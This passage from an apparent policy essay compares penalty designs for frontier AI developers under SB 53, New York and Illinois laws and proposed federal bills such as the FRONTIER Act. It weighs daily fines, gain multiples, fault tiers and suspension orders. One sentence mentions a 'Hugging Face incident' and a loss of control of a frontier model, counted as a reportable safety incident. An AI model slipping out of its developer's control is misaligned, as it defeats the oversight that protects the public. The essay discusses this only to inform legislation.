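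Revenue is only loosely related to what a company gains by breaking a rule. The $600 million in the table would be the same if the developer had withheld the report for one day, or if the report had contained nothing of interest. A percentage cap therefore relies almost entirely on whoever sets the actual amount to fit the penalty to the violation, and European regulators have usually chosen a small fraction of what the law allows. It also works badly at both ends of the market, since a start-up with no sales would owe nothing without a minimum like the EU's €15 million, while most of Alphabet's penalty would depend on its advertising business.

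### A penalty for each day

A daily penalty settles how to count a continuing violation, which SB 53 leaves open, and gives the company a reason to end it. Under a single $1 million cap, a developer already a week past the deadline may save nothing by publishing the next day. At $1 million a day, waiting another week costs up to $7 million.

In the example, the company gains about $274,000 from each day of delay, so a $1 million daily penalty deters it whenever the chance of paying is above 27%, however long the delay lasts. But a daily penalty can be too low to deter. New York's $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement would total $60,000 over 60 days, less than the $100,000 that the earlier example assumed a report would cost to write.

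The formula can also produce very large penalties for unintentional violations. A developer that misreads a requirement and learns of its mistake a year later would face a maximum penalty of $365 million, which a court might strike down as excessive. One remedy is to count days only from when the attorney general notifies the company. If the notice came on day 45, the maximum in the example would fall from $60 million to $15 million. But a company could then continue a hidden violation without penalty until somebody found it, so this remedy works better for missing public documents than for concealed test results.

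Daily penalties are harder to apply to single acts. If a developer releases a model without running a promised test, the law has to specify whether the violation ended on the day of release or continues until the developer runs the test.

### Multiples of the gain and disgorgement

Setting the penalty as a multiple of the company's gain from the violation follows directly from the economic test. The company breaks even when the multiple equals one divided by the probability of paying, so a penalty of three times the gain deters only if that probability is above one in three. The amount depends on the violation, not on the size of the company.

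The gain would be hard to prove, because a court would have to work out how many customers would have left if they had read the report, and the company would hold most of the evidence. If the gain were 0.1% of sales instead of 1%, the triple penalty would fall to $4.9 million. At 5% it would be $247 million. A careless company may have gained nothing, in which case it would pay no penalty even if its carelessness was dangerous.

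Export control law avoids part of this problem by basing the maximum penalty on the value of the transaction, which appears in a contract. It also sets a fixed maximum for cases where the transaction was small. A House bill summarized in LegisTrack's *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* would raise the fixed maximum from $300,000 to $1.2 million and the transaction-based maximum from twice the transaction's value to four times. An AI law could use the value of contracts signed while a report was missing, although that would overstate the developer's gain, since most customers would have signed anyway.

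Disgorgement only takes away the profit, so by itself it can't deter a company that has any chance of escaping it. Adding it to SB 53's penalty would bring the total in the example to $17.4 million, and the company would still expect to profit unless its chance of paying was above 94%. Disgorgement is more useful alongside a large penalty, because it prevents a company from keeping an unexpectedly big profit. It also has a moral appeal that arbitrary sums lack, since few people would defend letting a company keep what it earned by breaking the law. But it needs the same proof of gain as a multiple does.

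### Tiers by intent and harm

A law can set different caps for different degrees of fault, whatever base it uses. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, the cap for the withheld report would have ranged from $10,000 for a harmless oversight to $10 million for knowingly creating a serious danger a second time.

Penalty tiers assure a company that a small lapse will lead to a small penalty, which addresses the complaint about million-dollar fines for paperwork. But they also give the attorney general more to prove, and any record of what the company knew will be in its own messages. A lower cap for unknowing violations also gives executives some reason not to ask questions. Drafters can reduce that incentive by applying the same cap to reckless violations as to knowing ones.

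Tiers based on actual harm make the penalty depend partly on luck, because two developers that skip the same test may cause very different amounts of harm. They also put the highest penalties on disasters that might bankrupt the company anyway. The July version of SB 53 avoided this by basing its tiers on risk instead of harm.

### Orders that stop a deployment

A court order can cost a developer far more than a fine, even though the order is meant to end a danger, not to punish. In the earlier example of a delayed release, the new model raised revenue by 10%, and half of the extra revenue was profit. An order keeping that model off the market would cost the company $2.7 million in profit a day, exceeding SB 53's $1 million cap in about nine hours.

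A much narrower order makes sense for a withheld report. A court could require the developer to publish it, and could punish the company for contempt if it refused. Obeying would cost the developer little, and the public would get the information, which a fine does not provide.

Orders that stop a model are harder to justify than fines because a mistaken order is expensive and also hurts customers. The government can refund a fine after an appeal, but it can't give back three months of lost sales. These orders therefore usually require evidence of serious danger, which makes them unsuitable for most disclosure violations.

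The California, New York and Illinois acts expressly give the attorney general only one of the powers described here, which is to sue for a penalty with a fixed cap per violation. In New York and Illinois, the cap is higher for repeat violations. An attorney general who wanted a model withdrawn would have to rely mainly on the older laws that the acts leave in place, as California's did in suing OpenAI.

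### Proposals in Congress

The most developed federal proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026), began as a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), a George Washington University paper, calls it GAAIA. The draft allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the website Your AI Reference (2026). The US attorney general could have sued for them, as could state attorneys general in some circumstances, and the provisions would have expired after three years, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

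In July the sponsors turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, as described by Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines several of the methods above:

- A developer that fails to register owes $10,000 a day.
- A violation of the rules on transparency, incident reports or audits carries up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation.
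- The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, can also ask for an injunction to enforce those rules.
- The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including its development and its use inside the company.

A developer that disobeys a suspension order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). At that rate, 60 days of disobedience would come to $600 million, or 3% of the example company's revenue. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Under the earlier assumptions, a provisional order followed by a final one would cost the developer about $370 million in profit on the new model.

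The bill would also have covered the Hugging Face incident, because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. A developer that kept such an incident secret for 60 days beyond the 72-hour deadline could owe $60 million.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets a minimum fine instead of a maximum. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy an advanced model unless they take part. The fine would be "not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation", according to the text reproduced by Congress.wiki. Biometric Update, a trade publication, judged that high enough to hurt even the largest companies. The minimum alone seems unlikely to do so, since it is less than 1% of what OpenAI earns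 in a day. The ban on deployment would matter much more, and a court could impose a fine above the minimum.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, relies on punishments other than fines. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced development until a new regulator had written rules. Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* that companies that violated the ban would face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The phrase usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business. This threat could deter a company that would not be deterred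 by any fine it could afford, but a court may hesitate to carry it out, and it would deter very little if nobody expected it to be carried out.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on the speed at which AI improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. None of them concerns the size of a fine. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, which leaked in October, would have required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the language on state laws was not precise enough and promised to revise it.

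| Proposal | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GAAIA | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for disobeying an emergency order | Referred to two House committees, July 2026 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | At least $1 million per day | Referred to a Senate committee, September 2025 |
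| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | "Corporate death penalty", up to 20 years in prison | Announced September 2026 |
| Amodei's outline | No amount among its five principles | Essay, November 2026 |

None of these proposals is law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described federal legislation as largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Amodei's ideas have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce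 them.

New York's March 2026 amendment lowered the RAISE Act's penalties. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI and Governor Newsom called for changes to California's rules concerning safety duties. As reported, neither proposal would change SB 53's $1 million penalty cap.

### The case against larger penalties

Opponents of larger penalties worry first that developers would become less candid. A developer writes its own framework and risk reports, and anything it writes can become evidence against it. If one broken promise can cost $600 million, its lawyers will remove every promise they can, and the public will learn less than it would under a small penalty.

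This is a serious objection to SB 53's design, which lets developers decide how much to promise. It applies less to a law that specifies what the documents must contain, because a vague document would then violate the law too. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. It would also penalize false statements in a model's transparency report only if the developer made them knowingly, which protects honest mistakes. The worry about candor is therefore at least as good a reason for clearer duties and a good-faith defense as for a low cap.

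A second objection is that companies that fear penalties will be too careful. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers. Economic theory gives the objection some support, since a large penalty can make a company delay a useful product to run a test that costs more than the harm it prevents.

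The danger of overcaution is smallest for disclosure, where an overcautious company just publishes a longer report than necessary. It is greater for vague safety duties and for orders that stop a model. Under SB 53, a developer can also drop a pointless test from its framework. If the harm could be catastrophic, a week's delay may be well worth accepting, so the objection depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

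Smaller companies have a stronger complaint about fixed daily penalties than about some other formulas, because a fixed amount takes a larger share of their revenue. Sixty days at $1 million a day is 0.3% of annual revenue for the developer in the example, but 12% for one that has just passed $500 million. The FRONTIER Act also covers much smaller companies. It classes developers as "large" once they have $50 million in revenue over three years, and some of its duties apply to developers with no revenue, so a 60-day penalty could exceed everything a company had earned. Opponents add that established firms can absorb such costs and may welcome rules that hold back their competitors.

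According to Fortune, Amodei responds that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain size. An exemption does nothing for a firm just above the threshold. Applying the percentage only to revenue over the threshold would help it more. At 3% of revenue above $500 million, a company with $600 million in sales would face a maximum penalty of $3 million, and the $20 billion developer would face one of $585 million. The FRONTIER Act's "large" developers are also less fragile than their revenue suggests, because they must have spent at least $1 billion on AI over the same three years.

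Companies also object to facing several states at once. Representative Scott Peters supported the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. If each state raised its penalties, one missing report could lead to several large claims for the same conduct. So far the states' duties conflict very little. Dunne describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a coherent set with shared definitions, and expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. Duplicate penalties are a real problem, but states could solve it simply by subtracting what the company has already paid elsewhere for the same violation. The FRONTIER Act instead suspends a state's suit while the federal government pursues the same violation.

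Some opponents argue that states should not set these penalties at all, because AI is a national matter. The Trump administration has threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflict with its policy, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Dunne recounts. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and its sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of such laws.

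That argument is about who should punish developers and doesn't justify small penalties. The federal bill's maximum for the withheld report is 60 times California's, and state attorneys general could sue for it. The risk for the public is that Congress might replace the state laws with something weaker, or never update what it enacts. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered GAAIA the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws made it harmful on balance as written. Anthropic argued in June that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, which includes penalties based on worldwide revenue.
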